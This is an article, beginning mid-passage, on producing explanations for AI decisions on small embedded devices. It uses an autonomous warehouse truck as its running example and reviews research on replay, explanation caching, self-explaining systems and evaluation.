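The manufacturer could also replace the camera with a distance sensor and use a readable rule that brakes the truck for anything closer than two metres. But then the truck would also brake for the pallets it is supposed to pick up. Or the manufacturer could keep the camera and put a decision tree after the network, with "person detected", distance and speed as inputs. For the stop at 14:07, the tree would record that a person was closer than two metres and the truck was moving faster than one metre per second. The engineer would know why the brake came on, but not why the network detected a person in an empty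 aisle.

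## Can the explanation be produced on another machine or at another time?

The truck's buyer wanted an explanation in every cycle, ten per second, and method B needs 30 ms for each. That is what pushed the processor's utilisation above 1. If the same method runs only once a second, the utilisation is:

40/100 + 45/100 + 30/1,000 = 0.88

This fits, and the routine uses the spare 15 ms in only two of the ten cycles. The chip and the method haven't changed, so part of the conflict came from requiring an explanation every cycle.

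The calculation covers only time. Method B also needs memory for its own copy of the data it works on while perception continues, and a copy of the whole picture would leave less than 40 kB free.

Explaining every tenth decision also wastes most of the explanations on an empty aisle. The nine decisions in between go unexplained, and the truck can travel three metres in that time.

### Explaining only the stops

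Running method B when the brake comes on makes more sense. A swinging strap could trigger the brake several times in a second, so the program should ignore new triggers for one second after each explanation starts. Utilisation then never exceeds 0.88 and, with one stop a minute, averages just over 0.85.

*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* applies the same idea to gateways that protect connected devices. A small program passes or drops each packet according to the current rules. A second, slower program monitors traffic over a longer period, scores the risk and changes the rules. If a camera suddenly contacts many unfamiliar addresses, the gateway can immediately limit its traffic for a fixed time. An administrator can extend, narrow or cancel the limit after learning, for example, that the camera's connection attempts rose far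 above their normal level.

The gateway would explain only suspicious events and a few samples of normal traffic. The framework lists the risk that an attacker could still cause so many suspicious events that explanations pile up. It proposes timing the explanation separately from the action and comparing gateways with and without explanations, but it contains no measurements of speed, memory or the usefulness of the explanations.

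The comparison with the truck is limited because a late explanation cannot put the pallet back on it, whereas cancelling a traffic restriction restores the camera's connection. The explanation can only influence what people do next, such as whether the engineer cleans the lens.

A brake trigger also misses the most dangerous error, in which the network overlooks a person and the truck keeps going. Because the truck doesn't brake, nothing triggers an explanation. The truck would need other triggers, such as a bump sensor, or the driver pressing the brake pedal when the network has detected nobody. These triggers come after the decisive picture, so the truck must keep about the last second of pictures in storage. Ten pictures take 1.5 MB, nearly three times the free Flash.

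### Recording now and explaining later

The chip doesn't have to compute an explanation if it records enough for another computer to repeat the original calculation. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) describes drawing a boundary around part of a system and recording everything that enters it, along with anything inside that could differ on a second run. Because processors are mostly deterministic, a second run with the recorded values reproduces the first.

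If engineers replay only the truck's network, the truck needs to record only the picture, provided the network keeps no information from earlier pictures. To replay the whole control program, the truck would also have to record its wheel sensor readings, clock readings, stored values such as the last speed, and the exact points in the program at which interrupts occurred. *HyCoR* (2021) points out that the overhead becomes prohibitive on chips with several processors unless the hardware helps.

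Industrial systems could already do this more than twenty years ago. In *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems* (2003), Sundmark, Thane and colleagues added recorders to an ABB industrial robot controller and a Saab radar warning system for military aircraft. They wanted to reproduce software faults that had occurred once and would not recur on demand.

The ABB controller had about 2.5 million lines of code and 70 tasks. The researchers recorded messages, sensor inputs and every switch between tasks, but stored the internal variables of only the three busiest tasks, which accounted for more than 96% of the data flow. Interrupts were harder to record because a loop runs the same instruction many times, so the instruction's address alone doesn't identify when an interrupt occurred. The researchers therefore also recorded checksums of the processor's registers and of the task's stack,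 where it keeps temporary data.

The most demanding recorder took 3% of the ABB controller's processor time. On the Saab system, where the researchers tested only the recording, it took about 2%. At the same share, recording on the truck would take 2 to 3 ms per cycle, which fits into the spare 15 ms.

Storage is a bigger problem. The ABB recorders produced 2 MB of data per second, which would fill the truck's free SRAM in 92 ms, less than one cycle. The Saab system produced 12 to 15 kB per second. At 15 kB per second, the free SRAM would hold the last 12 seconds of data and the free Flash the last 37 seconds. But a microcontroller's Flash typically lasts about 10,000 erasures, so continuously overwriting a log there would wear it out in about four days. The truck should keep the running log in SRAM and copy it to Flash only after a trigger.

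Replay is also harder when logs overwrite their oldest entries, because some logs reach further back than others and a replay can start only at a moment that all of them cover. *Availability Guarantee for Deterministic Replay Starting Points in Real-Time Systems* (Huselius, Thane and Sundmark, 2003) studies how to guarantee such a moment. If the truck's speed log covers ten seconds and its picture log three tenths of a second, engineers can replay only the last three tenths of a second of the whole system. Replaying the network alone avoids this problem, because it can start from any stored picture.

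A memory card would remove most of the storage limit. An 8 GB card holds about 53,000 uncompressed pictures, almost an hour and a half at ten per second. An investigator could then get an explanation of every decision before a stop, which was the reason for requiring one in every cycle. The truck would have to write 1.5 MB per second without delaying the brake, and the card would have to survive the accident.

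### Will the second run give the same answer?

A workstation that repeats the network's calculation may get a slightly different result, because different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders and the order affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that up to 101.

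These differences are usually tiny, but they can change the decision when a score is close to the braking threshold. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) describes inputs constructed to get different labels from different machines running the same network.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, studied the problem for language models on data-centre graphics processors. Repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as certain conditions stayed the same:

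- the type of hardware
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- the software versions
- the way several processors divided the work
- the number of inputs processed together

The exceptions came from routines that added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

The truck should be an easier case, because it processes one picture at a time on a single processor, in 8-bit integers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that integer sums are exact in any order, as long as they don't exceed the largest number the chip can store. According to the documentation of Arm's *CMSIS NN*, a library of neural-network routines for Cortex-M processors, its results match bit for bit those of the reference version of TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, which engineers can run on a workstation.

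An added accelerator chip might not give exactly the same results as the workstation. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* allows for hardware whose results deviate slightly. The manufacturer can test for this before the truck enters service, and should in any case store a checksum of the last feature maps with each picture. If the workstation produces the same checksum, the replay has almost certainly repeated the original calculation. If the checksums differ, somebody has probably loaded the wrong version, or the truck's hardware made an error.

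Besides the picture and the checksum, the record must include the version numbers of the network, of the code that prepares the picture, and of the control program with its braking threshold. The truck doesn't have to store 1.5 MB of weights each time, because the manufacturer can archive every release. Compressing the picture as a JPEG would save space but alter the pixels, so the replay would not be exact unless the network had also used the compressed picture.

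Once the replay works, engineers can use methods that were impractical on the truck. The computer in Dehghani and colleagues' study of CAM took about 45 ms to process a batch of 16 pictures. At that rate, LIME with 5,000 copies would take about 14 seconds, compared with 25 minutes in the truck's spare time. Engineers could also store only the last feature maps, at 28 kB per stop. The free Flash would then hold 19 stops instead of three pictures, but engineers could compute only explanations that start from those maps, such as CAM.

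### Asking a server

A replay in the workshop may come hours after the stop, but a server connected by radio could return an explanation while the driver is still in the aisle. Singh and Roy designed such a service, which reuses earlier explanations when it can.

The service uses CLIP, a network far too large for a microcontroller, to compute an embedding of each new picture. An embedding is a list of numbers that is similar for pictures with similar content. The service searches its stored explanations for those with the closest embeddings. It returns one if the embeddings are close enough, the model gave the same answer for both pictures, and the recorded fidelity meets the user's requirement. If the model has changed since the explanation was stored, the service first tests the explanation on 15 altered copies of the new picture.

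When no stored explanation is suitable, the service computes a new one. It tries the highest-fidelity methods first and looks for a machine that can run them in time, which can be the device itself, a nearby server or the cloud.

Singh and Roy tested the service in three scenarios: a factory with 150 inspection devices, a fleet of 80 vehicles, and 200 patients being monitored. Each scenario had five nearby servers with graphics processors, and they ran each 24-hour test five times. They compared the service with simpler systems that compute every explanation from scratch.

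| Where the explanation comes from | Average response | Fidelity | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device itself | 127 ms | 0.941 | 58 |
| The cloud | 95 ms | 0.945 | 72 |
| A nearby server | 68 ms | Not reported | 98 |
| The service with stored explanations | 42 ms | 0.923 | 187 |

Fidelity here is 1 minus the average gap between the model's output and the output that the explanation predicts.

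The service was fast because it answered 72% of requests with stored explanations. Without them, its response time rose by 86% to about 78 ms, which is slower than the plain nearby server. The service's throughput was 1.9 times that of the nearby server. The paper's figure of 3.2 times is relative to the slowest system in the comparison.

Singh and Roy describe the service's fidelity as statistically equivalent to that of fresh explanations. Their figures don't support this, because the service's 95% confidence interval (0.915 to 0.931) is below both fresh values. The vehicle fleet is the scenario closest to the truck. It had the lowest share of reused explanations (68.5%), and its fidelity of 0.915 was below the target of 0.92.

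The service also needs a program on each device, which may be too demanding for devices with less than 1 GB of memory. The truck has far less, since 1 GB is about 2,000 times its SRAM. It could still send its picture to the server and leave everything else to the server. Sending the picture would take about 0.12 seconds at 10 megabits per second.

### When a stored explanation is wrong

Suppose a worker stood on the left of an aisle yesterday and the truck stopped correctly. Today it stops in the same aisle because of a strap hanging on the right. The racks and the light are the same, so the embeddings could well be close, and the network's output was "person" both times. The service may then return yesterday's heatmap, which highlights empty floor in today's picture, and the maintenance engineer would look for the fault in the wrong place.

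Singh and Roy's definition of a valid explanation excludes this by requiring enough fidelity for the new input. But the procedure they list checks only the fidelity recorded for the old input, unless the model version has changed. They report that their test caught 95.5% of invalid explanations in an experiment where the model changed every six hours. That figure doesn't show how often a stored explanation is wrong when the model hasn't changed.

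Robotics researchers have a similar problem when they reuse a network's intermediate results from one moment to the next. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that motion or a change of task can invalidate stored results even when the pixels look much the same. It recommends comparing runs with and without reuse, including runs with sudden changes.

The remedy is to check every stored explanation against the new input. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this for stored answers from language models, reusing them only if freshly retrieved documents still support them. For the truck, the server could run the usual blurring test on today's picture, using the region that yesterday's heatmap highlights.

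This check takes one extra pass, so it is worthwhile if the alternative is LIME with 1,000 passes. If a server can run Grad-CAM on the truck's network, there is little reason to store explanations, since computing a new heatmap takes hardly longer than the check.

### Explanations before deployment

Engineers can also use explanations while designing a device, then apply what they learn to the design without shipping the explanations themselves. Gamatié and Wang (2024) tried this in *Explainable AI for Embedded Systems Design* and found very little similar work, if any.

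The case study concerned non-volatile memory, which keeps its data without power. Writing to it can take up to 75 times as much time or energy as reading. Programs often write a value that is already there, so reading first and skipping unnecessary writes can save time or energy. When the value does differ, the extra read is wasted, so a compiler should add this check only to instructions that usually write the value already stored.

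The researchers trained a neural network to recognise such instructions from 76 yes-or-no features of the program code. Their data covered 89,000 write instructions from 222 programs, about 10% of which always wrote the value that was already there. Of the instructions the network flagged, 60% were redundant, but it found only 29% of all the redundant ones.

SHAP showed that writing a zero pushed the network towards "redundant", while adding to a counter pushed it the other way. Both results agree with earlier research. Anchors, a second method, looks for a rule under which the network nearly always gives the same answer. One of its rules described an integer zero written in the main part of a program by an instruction that always runs. Another had 31 conditions, only two of them informative.

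The network was weak partly because more than half of the instructions in the data had the same features as others with the opposite label. This happened because whether a write is redundant also depends on the values the program handles. An explanation can be faithful to such a model and still mislead an engineer about memory.

As a check, Gamatié and Wang compared the SHAP values for combinations of features with the actual share of redundant writes, and found that the two tended to rise together. The check is sensible, but it makes SHAP look less necessary, since the actual shares already show which combinations matter. They outline a compiler that would use the findings but do not measure how much energy it would save.

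The finished device would use no resources for explanations. The truck's manufacturer could work the same way and compute heatmaps for thousands of test pictures on a workstation. If the network often mistakes hanging straps for legs, the engineers can retrain it or warn drivers about the problem in driver training, which EASA counts as latent explainability.

### Who gets an explanation this way?

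The maintenance engineer and the accident investigator gain the most from producing the explanation later or on another machine, because they can wait for a replay and use any method on the recorded picture. They gain nothing if the truck didn't save it. The certifier benefits from explanations computed during development, though these can't establish how the brake behaves in general.

The driver is the hardest person to provide with an explanation, because a replay comes too late and a server helps only while the connection works, which is never certain between tall metal racks. The truck must therefore produce the message itself. "Person detected" takes no extra computation, because the network's score already indicates it, but the driver still doesn't know where to look or whether the network was wrong.

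Recording and sending pictures also affects the people in them, because a truck that keeps every picture puts the warehouse staff under surveillance. Singh and Roy warn that even stored explanations can reveal sensitive information, and recommend encryption where privacy is critical. The operator could keep the server on site, save only the pictures taken around a trigger, and delete them after a few weeks. Blurring faces before storage would be less useful, because it changes the input, so the replay would no longer be exact.

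## Can a system explain itself from its engineers' models?

At 16:20 the truck's right wheel spins on a wet patch, and the truck stops again. The spin makes the two wheel sensors report different speeds, and a rule in the control program brakes the truck whenever that happens. The neural network plays no part in this stop. An engineer wrote the rule in ordinary code, but the driver still sees only that the truck has stopped in an empty aisle.

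Software and circuits can be hard to understand even without machine learning. Drechsler, Lüth and colleagues write in *Towards Self-Explaining Digital Systems* that such systems "may at times appear unfathomable" as they grow more complex. But engineers usually have a model of the control software, such as a specification or a state diagram, and a program can look up the reason for an action in that model. A system that explains its own behaviour in this way while it runs is called self-explaining.

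### The stop at 16:20 in four steps

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposed MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain), a framework for building such systems. The details of the truck's stop below are invented to show how the framework works.

While the truck drives, the program monitors it by saving a short record in every cycle. The record contains the speed from each wheel sensor, the brake pressure, the time, whether the network has detected a person, whether the driver is on the platform, and whether the driver has pressed the brake pedal. Each record takes eight bytes, so the records from the last minute fit into 4.8 kB of the truck's 184 kB of free SRAM.

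The program then analyses the records to check whether anyone needs an explanation. The driver can ask for one by pressing a button. The program can also look for behaviour likely to surprise people, such as the brake coming on when the driver hasn't touched the pedal. Blumreiter and colleagues suggest other signs, including irregular sensor readings and conflicting commands.

The program builds the explanation using an explanation model, which links the system's actions to their possible causes. The simplest kind is a tree. The truck's tree has "truck stops" at the top and, below it, the four reasons for which the control program can brake without the driver. Each reason has a condition to check against the record.

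| Possible cause | Condition | Record at 16:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the path | The network has detected a person | No person detected |
| Driver has stepped off | The platform switch is open | Closed |
| Brake pressure too low | Below 60 bar | 95 bar |
| Wheel speeds disagree | More than 0.5 m/s apart for three cycles | 1.8 and 2.9 m/s for three cycles |

Only the last condition is true, so the program selects that cause. It then goes one level down the tree and chooses between a spinning wheel and a faulty sensor. The readings agreed again after 0.4 seconds, while the truck was still rolling, so a spinning wheel is more likely.

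Finally, the program puts the result into words using a recipient model, which describes what a group of people wants to know and in what form. The driver reads "Right wheel slipped, check the floor". The maintenance engineer gets the rule that applied the brake, both speeds, how long they differed, and the causes the program ruled out.

All this takes only a few comparisons. A tree with 20 causes and two 60-character sentences for each would occupy about 2.4 kB of Flash.

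Selecting a cause is harder when either of two conditions would have been enough. Suppose a person had stepped into the aisle in the same cycle. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) describes a test from the philosophers Hume and Lewis, by which something is a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. By this test, neither the person nor the wheel caused the stop, because either alone would have stopped the truck. Blumreiter and colleagues report both causes when this happens in their example. The truck's message should name the person first, because that matters more to a driver who is about to set off.

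### Using scenarios as the model

Someone who knows the truck has to write the tree by hand and think of every cause in advance. The tree also describes only single moments, so the system can't use it to answer questions such as "When can I drive on?"

Blumreiter and colleagues therefore sketch a second kind of explanation model, made of short scenarios that a computer can run. Their example is a car that has to stop at roadworks even though the road ahead looks free. Each scenario contains a rule for the traffic controller and a sentence that explains it. The program combines the sentences from the rules that forbade the car to enter, and tells the driver that other cars are coming through and a priority vehicle has registered. If the driver asks why there is a priority vehicle, the program searches the earlier states and finds when an emergency vehicle registered. It could also run the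 scenarios forward to estimate when the car may pass.

Dominik and Drechsler reuse scenarios that some development teams already write as specifications and tests. These scenarios have a fixed form, and one for the truck might be "Given that the truck is moving, when the wheel speeds differ by more than 0.5 m/s for three cycles, then the brake comes on." A program can rephrase this as the reason for a stop. Their case study uses the method to explain exceptions, the events that interrupt a processor's normal work.

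Generating explanations from the engineers' scenarios saves the work of building a separate explanation model. But a scenario describes what the engineers intended, and a fault in the code can make the truck behave differently. Running the scenarios as automatic tests will catch some of these faults, but only in the situations the scenarios cover.

### Overhead in working prototypes

Few self-explaining systems exist outside research papers. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and found that most approaches were still conceptual and that there was no standard way to evaluate them.

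One of the exceptions, Fey and Drechsler's *Self-Explaining Digital Systems*, measured the overhead of adding explanations to the circuit design of a small robot's controller. The robot drives towards noise when its battery is strong and towards light when it isn't, and turns away from anything it bumps into. Whenever one part of the controller acts, it stores the causes in a small memory and passes the entry's number to the next part, which stores that number along with its own action. A user can follow these numbers back from a motor command to the sensor readings and requirements that led to it.

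| Entries in each memory | Storage bits | Logic gates |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 113 | 5,692 |
| 4 | 437 | 8,643 |
| 32 | 2,250 | 21,714 |
| 256 | 16,605 | 123,572 |

With 256 entries, the circuit has almost 22 times as many gates as before, including the logic for reading and writing the new memories. But a microcontroller already has memory, and the explanations would need only about 2 KB of it, or 1% of the truck's free SRAM.

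The entries cover only recent events. Fey and Drechsler estimate that 256 entries cover about 3,300 cycles, but their counts for the smaller memories imply roughly 1,000 events in 10,000 cycles, so the true figure is probably closer to 2,500 cycles.

Development work may be a bigger problem than memory. The explanations added 147 lines of code to a design of 257 lines. On the truck, many of these lines would be inside the brake software, so engineers couldn't easily separate them from it and would have to develop them to the same safety level.

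The records also showed that, in one case, the robot's battery level changed after the controller had chosen a direction and speed but before it set the motors. Fey and Drechsler leave open whether this was a fault, but a designer would want to know about it.

They call a system self-explaining only if every externally visible action has an explanation that leads back to inputs and requirements. The truck's stop at 14:07 doesn't meet this standard because its causes can be traced from the brake only as far as the network's score, which is neither an input nor a requirement.

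### Searching for a cause while the machine runs

The robot records only causes that its designers have written into the code. A program that has to work out causes itself needs far more resources.

Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026), in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, wrote such a program. In one example, a traffic controller orders a self-driving vehicle to proceed, but the vehicle brakes. The program lists the order, the expected response and everything the vehicle assumes, including "a pedestrian is present" and "a vehicle must stop for a pedestrian". A solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy many conditions at once, finds that these conditions can't all hold. The program then removes the vehicle's assumptions one at a time until the conflict disappears, and the removed assumptions are the explanation.

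Here the program removed the assumption "a pedestrian is present". Removing the rule about stopping would also have resolved the conflict, so the explanation depends on which assumption the program tries first. Developers can control this by giving each assumption a weight.

The pedestrian example took 0.07 seconds of processor time and 54.5 MB of memory with one vehicle, and 0.60 seconds with ten. For a wind turbine, a model with 10 states took 0.22 seconds and 25 MB, and one with 31 states took 71.52 seconds and 102 MB. Part of this increase came from searching longer sequences, which grew from 7 steps to 28. But even 25 MB is almost 50 times the truck's entire SRAM. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider this kind of solving infeasible in real time, and plan to store explanations for expected problems in advance. The truck could then look up explanations faster, but again only for problems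 that somebody had expected.

A better search algorithm can reduce the computation needed to find an explanation without making the explanation worse. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) compares an exact search with two other algorithms on 32 failures in a simulator, counting the simulation runs each needs. One of the two needed drastically fewer runs than the exact search, but its explanations were larger and less precise. The other also needed fewer runs than the exact search, and it found the exact explanation in every case examined. Without this third algorithm, the choice would have looked like a trade-off between simulation runs and precision.

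### Engineers' models and operating data

A program can also learn explanations from data the machine collects in use. *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Akbari and Drechsler, compares this approach with explanations from engineers' models. The table combines the survey's main points with storage estimates for the truck, since the survey gives none.

| | Engineers' models | Operating data |
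|---|---|---|
| Work in advance | Experts build the model | Collecting data and training |
| Computation in use | Reasoning with the model | Running the trained model |
| Storage on the truck | 2.4 kB for the tree and 4.8 kB for one minute of records | 2.3 MB for the records of an eight-hour shift |
| Most reliable | In situations the model covers | In situations similar to the data |
| Common reasons for failure | The model is incomplete or wrong | Noise and chance patterns |

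The records of one shift would take up more than four times the truck's 548 kB of free Flash. The truck would have to send them to another computer, which could train a small decision tree and return it. The tree might take less than a kilobyte, far less storage than the data needed to train it. If the learned model is a neural network, as in one of the survey's examples, it would also compete with the camera network for processor time.

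Another of the survey's examples is similar to the truck. Plambeck and colleagues mounted a laser-based positioning system on a forklift and trained decision trees to find out which conditions affected its behaviour. The trees consistently identified the influential factors and were easy to follow, though the data set was small and covered few conditions.

The truck's operating data might show that most wheel-speed stops happen on Mondays, which no engineer would have put in the tree. The reason could be that cleaners wash the floor on Monday mornings. An engineer can't tell from the data whether the day or the washing matters, and the data may include too few stops to show any pattern.

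Akbari and Drechsler consider models better suited to safety-critical and heavily regulated systems, and data better suited to complex systems that keep changing. They base this view on a few representative methods, most of which nobody has tested at a realistic scale. They add that researchers still need to compare the methods on speed, explanation size and user trust.

Some methods combine the two sources. CIRCE, for example, responds to a question by simulating variations of the situation and training a small decision tree on the results. This avoids storing a complete model of causes, but it requires a simulation of the machine, and the answers may be unstable when the cause is rare. For the truck, the simulation would be better run in the workshop.

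### What should a self-explaining system be able to do?

MAB-EX describes the steps but leaves most details to the developers. *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study* (Leue, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, collects 77 architectural requirements for such a system from the literature. It also derives 21 user requirements, which are more abstract, from a case study of a transport management system. Many of the 77 architectural requirements are optional, such as producing several explanations in parallel or deciding which one is most urgent.

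The two lists largely matched. Every user requirement had an architectural counterpart, and only some very technical architectural requirements had no matching user requirement. But MAB-EX did not yet explicitly cover everything the users needed. The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence because the same people drew up both.

In a 2026 paper, Leue and colleagues reduced the architectural list to nine general requirements. The system must be able to produce an explanation that is correct, that people understand, and that measurably helps them. Whether people understand it depends on its presentation and content. Developers should also be able to adapt the explanation's timing and scope, and to model the system, its surroundings and the person who receives the explanation.

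Correctness is the hardest of these to achieve because it has to be provable, and Leue and colleagues concede that a model of the surroundings always simplifies them. Engineers might prove that the truck's brake comes on when the wheel speeds disagree, but not that the floor was wet.

None of the nine requirements limits memory, processor time or energy. "Timing" refers only to whether the explanation comes before, during or after the event. Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022), however, say that a useful self-explanation must be efficient to compute as well as understandable to the addressee. For a microcontroller, a developer would have to add limits in milliseconds and kilobytes, because a system could meet all nine requirements and still be too slow for the truck.

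### When the model no longer matches the truck

Suppose the manufacturer updates the control program but not the explanation tree. The truck now also stops when its motor overheats, and the permitted difference between the wheel speeds rises from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s.

If the motor overheats on a straight stretch, none of the tree's conditions is true, but the program can at least report that the cause is unknown. For this case, MAB-EX includes a component that updates the explanation model by machine learning or by asking an expert. The first explanation comes late, but the program can give it immediately if the same thing happens again. Blumreiter and colleagues suggest connecting several systems through a cloud service, so one engineer's answer could reach every truck in the fleet.

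The outdated tree can be worse than no tree if the motor overheats in a bend, where the wheels normally turn at different speeds. A difference of 0.6 m/s no longer triggers the brake, but it still satisfies the tree's old condition. The program then wrongly reports the wheels as the cause, and the maintenance engineer may replace a sensor that works.

A version check would prevent this error. The tree would contain the version number of the control program it describes, and the truck would give no explanation if it was running a different version. The manufacturer could also generate the tree's conditions from the same file as the braking rules, so that a new limit changes both. If the code that applies the brake also records the cause, as in Fey and Drechsler's robot, the truck doesn't need a separate tree, although a programmer can still change a rule and forget to update its label.

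Engineers can check these labels too. Fey and Drechsler used model checking, which searches every state a design can reach, to prove that both motors were running forwards at full speed whenever the robot's explanation was "straight". Repeating such a proof after every update would reveal some outdated explanations before the truck leaves the workshop.

None of these checks detects changes in the machine itself. Tyres wear down and sensors age while the software version stays the same, so a model that was right for a new truck gradually becomes wrong. Akbari and Drechsler note that it remains difficult to update explanation models frequently at run time. In a safety-critical system, somebody would also have to check each new explanation that the driver might act on.

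### Explaining the chip

An explanation derived from the software's model also assumes that the chip works as designed. If a hardware fault changes the stored brake pressure from 95 bar to 31 bar, the truck stops and the tree reports low pressure, although nothing is wrong with the brake.

Speith and colleagues propose *explainable hardware*, which would make microchips understandable to the people who depend on them. They say chips are opaque for several reasons. Few people have the knowledge to inspect one, and a large chip can contain more than 100 billion transistors. Designers describe the functions they want in a high-level language, and automated tools turn that description into a circuit, which for complex designs can differ on every run. Companies also hide details to protect their designs, and production is spread across many countries.

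No established methods exist, so the proposal borrows five from the chip industry: manufacturing at trusted domestic plants, standards and certification, openly published designs, testing and verification, and physical analysis of finished chips. These take none of the truck's 15 ms because they happen outside the truck. But a certificate mainly gives people a reason to trust the chip, and most of them won't understand any better how the chip works.

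To test their framework, Speith and colleagues asked 18 hardware experts to rate how well each method suits different groups, on a scale from 1 to 5. No method reached a moderate rating for end users. Standards and certification came closest, with an average of 2.6. The experts also thought trusted manufacturing and open designs were of limited use to most groups other than manufacturers, although both are part of the EU's strategy for its chip industry.

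Speith and colleagues recruited the 18 experts through professional networks and referrals, and most were chip designers or manufacturers. The ratings for end users are therefore the experts' guesses about what another group needs. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the survey as a way to find gaps for further research.

They suggest a label for hardware, similar to the nutrition labels on food. They also think information about a chip's functions and connections could help people judge why it failed and whether a replacement part would fit. This information would help the truck's maintenance engineer, who otherwise has no easy way to tell a faulty chip from a faulty pressure sensor.

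## What should be researched, and how would progress be measured?

Software researchers have drawn up two agendas for explainable systems, one at a seminar in 2019 and one in 2022. Both mainly cover how engineers should define, design and check explanations. An agenda for small devices also has to cover time and memory limits, such as the truck's 15 ms and 184 kB.

### The agendas of 2019 and 2022

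Participants in the 2019 seminar split into four working groups. According to *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, the first group found that people used "explainability" in different senses. Two of its members, Bohlender and Köhl, published their definition the same year. The second group found no reference framework or design method for self-explaining systems, so its members developed MAB-EX.

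The other two groups listed more open problems. The testing group asked how to explain a test result that nobody can reproduce, and how to explain one when no specification exists, as in machine learning. The safety and security group wanted every explanation to have a stated quality and a metric for that quality. The testing group also raised timing, but as something to explain. In one scenario, a developer wants to know what makes a system reach its worst-case execution time.

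The definition and the framework are in use, but much of the rest has not been put into practice. *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness* (Schwammberger, 2024) describes a method for extracting explanation models from the models engineers already have. Five years after the seminar, the method was still conceptual, with worked examples for a self-driving controller and for digital twins.

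The 2022 roadmap for explainability engineering, which came out of an interdisciplinary workshop, noted that hardly anyone had studied how to engineer explainability systematically and called for methods from requirements and software engineering. Chazette and colleagues partly answered that call the same year with six activities: defining a vision, analysing the stakeholders, analysing the back end, weighing trade-offs, designing the explanation and evaluating it. Droste, Deters and colleagues, in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, have since worked on a taxonomy of what users need explained. But Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto still see no systematic way to carry explainability through a whole development project.

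### Eight engineers at Daimler Truck

In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to collect, write down and check explainability requirements for a real product while thinking aloud. The product, Active Side Guard Assist, detects cyclists and pedestrians beside a truck.

For each of the three steps, the researchers split the participants into groups that used different standard techniques. Some collected requirements by interview, others by brainstorming or by analysing the user's tasks. Afterwards everyone discussed the difficulties, and three of the researchers coded the recordings by theme.

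The first problem was that participants understood the word "explanation" differently depending on their jobs. In the brainstorming sessions, they drifted to discussing performance and safety, which are easier to measure. In the second step, they didn't know how to make their requirements testable. By the third step, they had little to test against, so they often discussed the wording of a requirement instead of whether an explanation would help anyone. Those who checked legal compliance struggled with the law's abstract terms and had no lawyer to ask.

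These findings are preliminary. The researchers recruited participants through existing contacts at one company, and only two or three people used each technique, so the study can't show which technique is better. It also didn't include a more familiar quality for comparison, such as "easy to use", which might have given the eight engineers similar trouble. Habiba and colleagues are still working on the next two phases, in which they will build a framework from these results and have practitioners at the company evaluate it.

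The finding about testability matters most for small devices. Engineers can't tell whether a requirement fits on a chip, or whether it may be relaxed, until someone states it in measurable terms. For the truck, the requirement might be that within two seconds of a stop, 90% of drivers can point to what the system reacted to. The numbers are only an example, but a team could test this requirement and work out a time budget from it.

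Six research topics follow from the truck's constraints. The literature describes the general problem behind each topic and, for some, a method from another field. The experiments and targets proposed below are inferences, mostly from the truck example.

### How much can a driver use in two seconds?

EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation during an emergency. Rueß describes a robotic copilot that diagnoses the fault to explain what went wrong. It works out a solution with the human pilot, using a model of what the pilot believes. The two positions are compatible if the pilot has minutes to respond. Only an experiment can show how much explanation is useful to a driver who has two seconds.

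Schwammberger calls an explanation good only if it measurably helps a group of people to understand. She cites a literature review that found a lack of empirical evidence that explanations do this.

In a possible experiment, drivers in a simulator experience a sudden stop and then see one of four displays for two seconds:

- nothing
- "Person detected"
- "Person detected, left"
- the camera picture with a heatmap

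The drivers then choose whether to wait, get off and look, or drive on. In some trials a hanging strap has caused the stop. In others the display is wrong, because a convincing display might lead drivers to no longer look for themselves. Researchers measure success by the share of safe decisions, counted separately for right and wrong displays. Repeating the experiment with five and ten seconds would show when extra detail starts to help.

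The number of drivers follows from the size of the effect. Suppose a better display raises the share of safe decisions from 70% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each display needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.15² ≈ 118 drivers

That is about 470 drivers for four displays if each judges one stop. Fewer would do if each judged several.

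If drivers do as well with "Person detected, left" as with a heatmap, the truck doesn't need to compute a heatmap for them.

### One board and four measurements

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) lists standard benchmarks among the field's open problems, including the question of what would serve as its ImageNet, the picture collection on which researchers compare image networks. In a survey for the paper, only 37% of 43 researchers cited rigorous research and testing as a reason for choosing their method in a project.

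Measurements of resource use are just as uneven. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 34 works that measure execution time. Most timed a fixed input on particular hardware, which gives a typical time, not a worst case. Singh and Roy define the cost of an explanation as the energy it takes, but their formula adds computing and transmission times.

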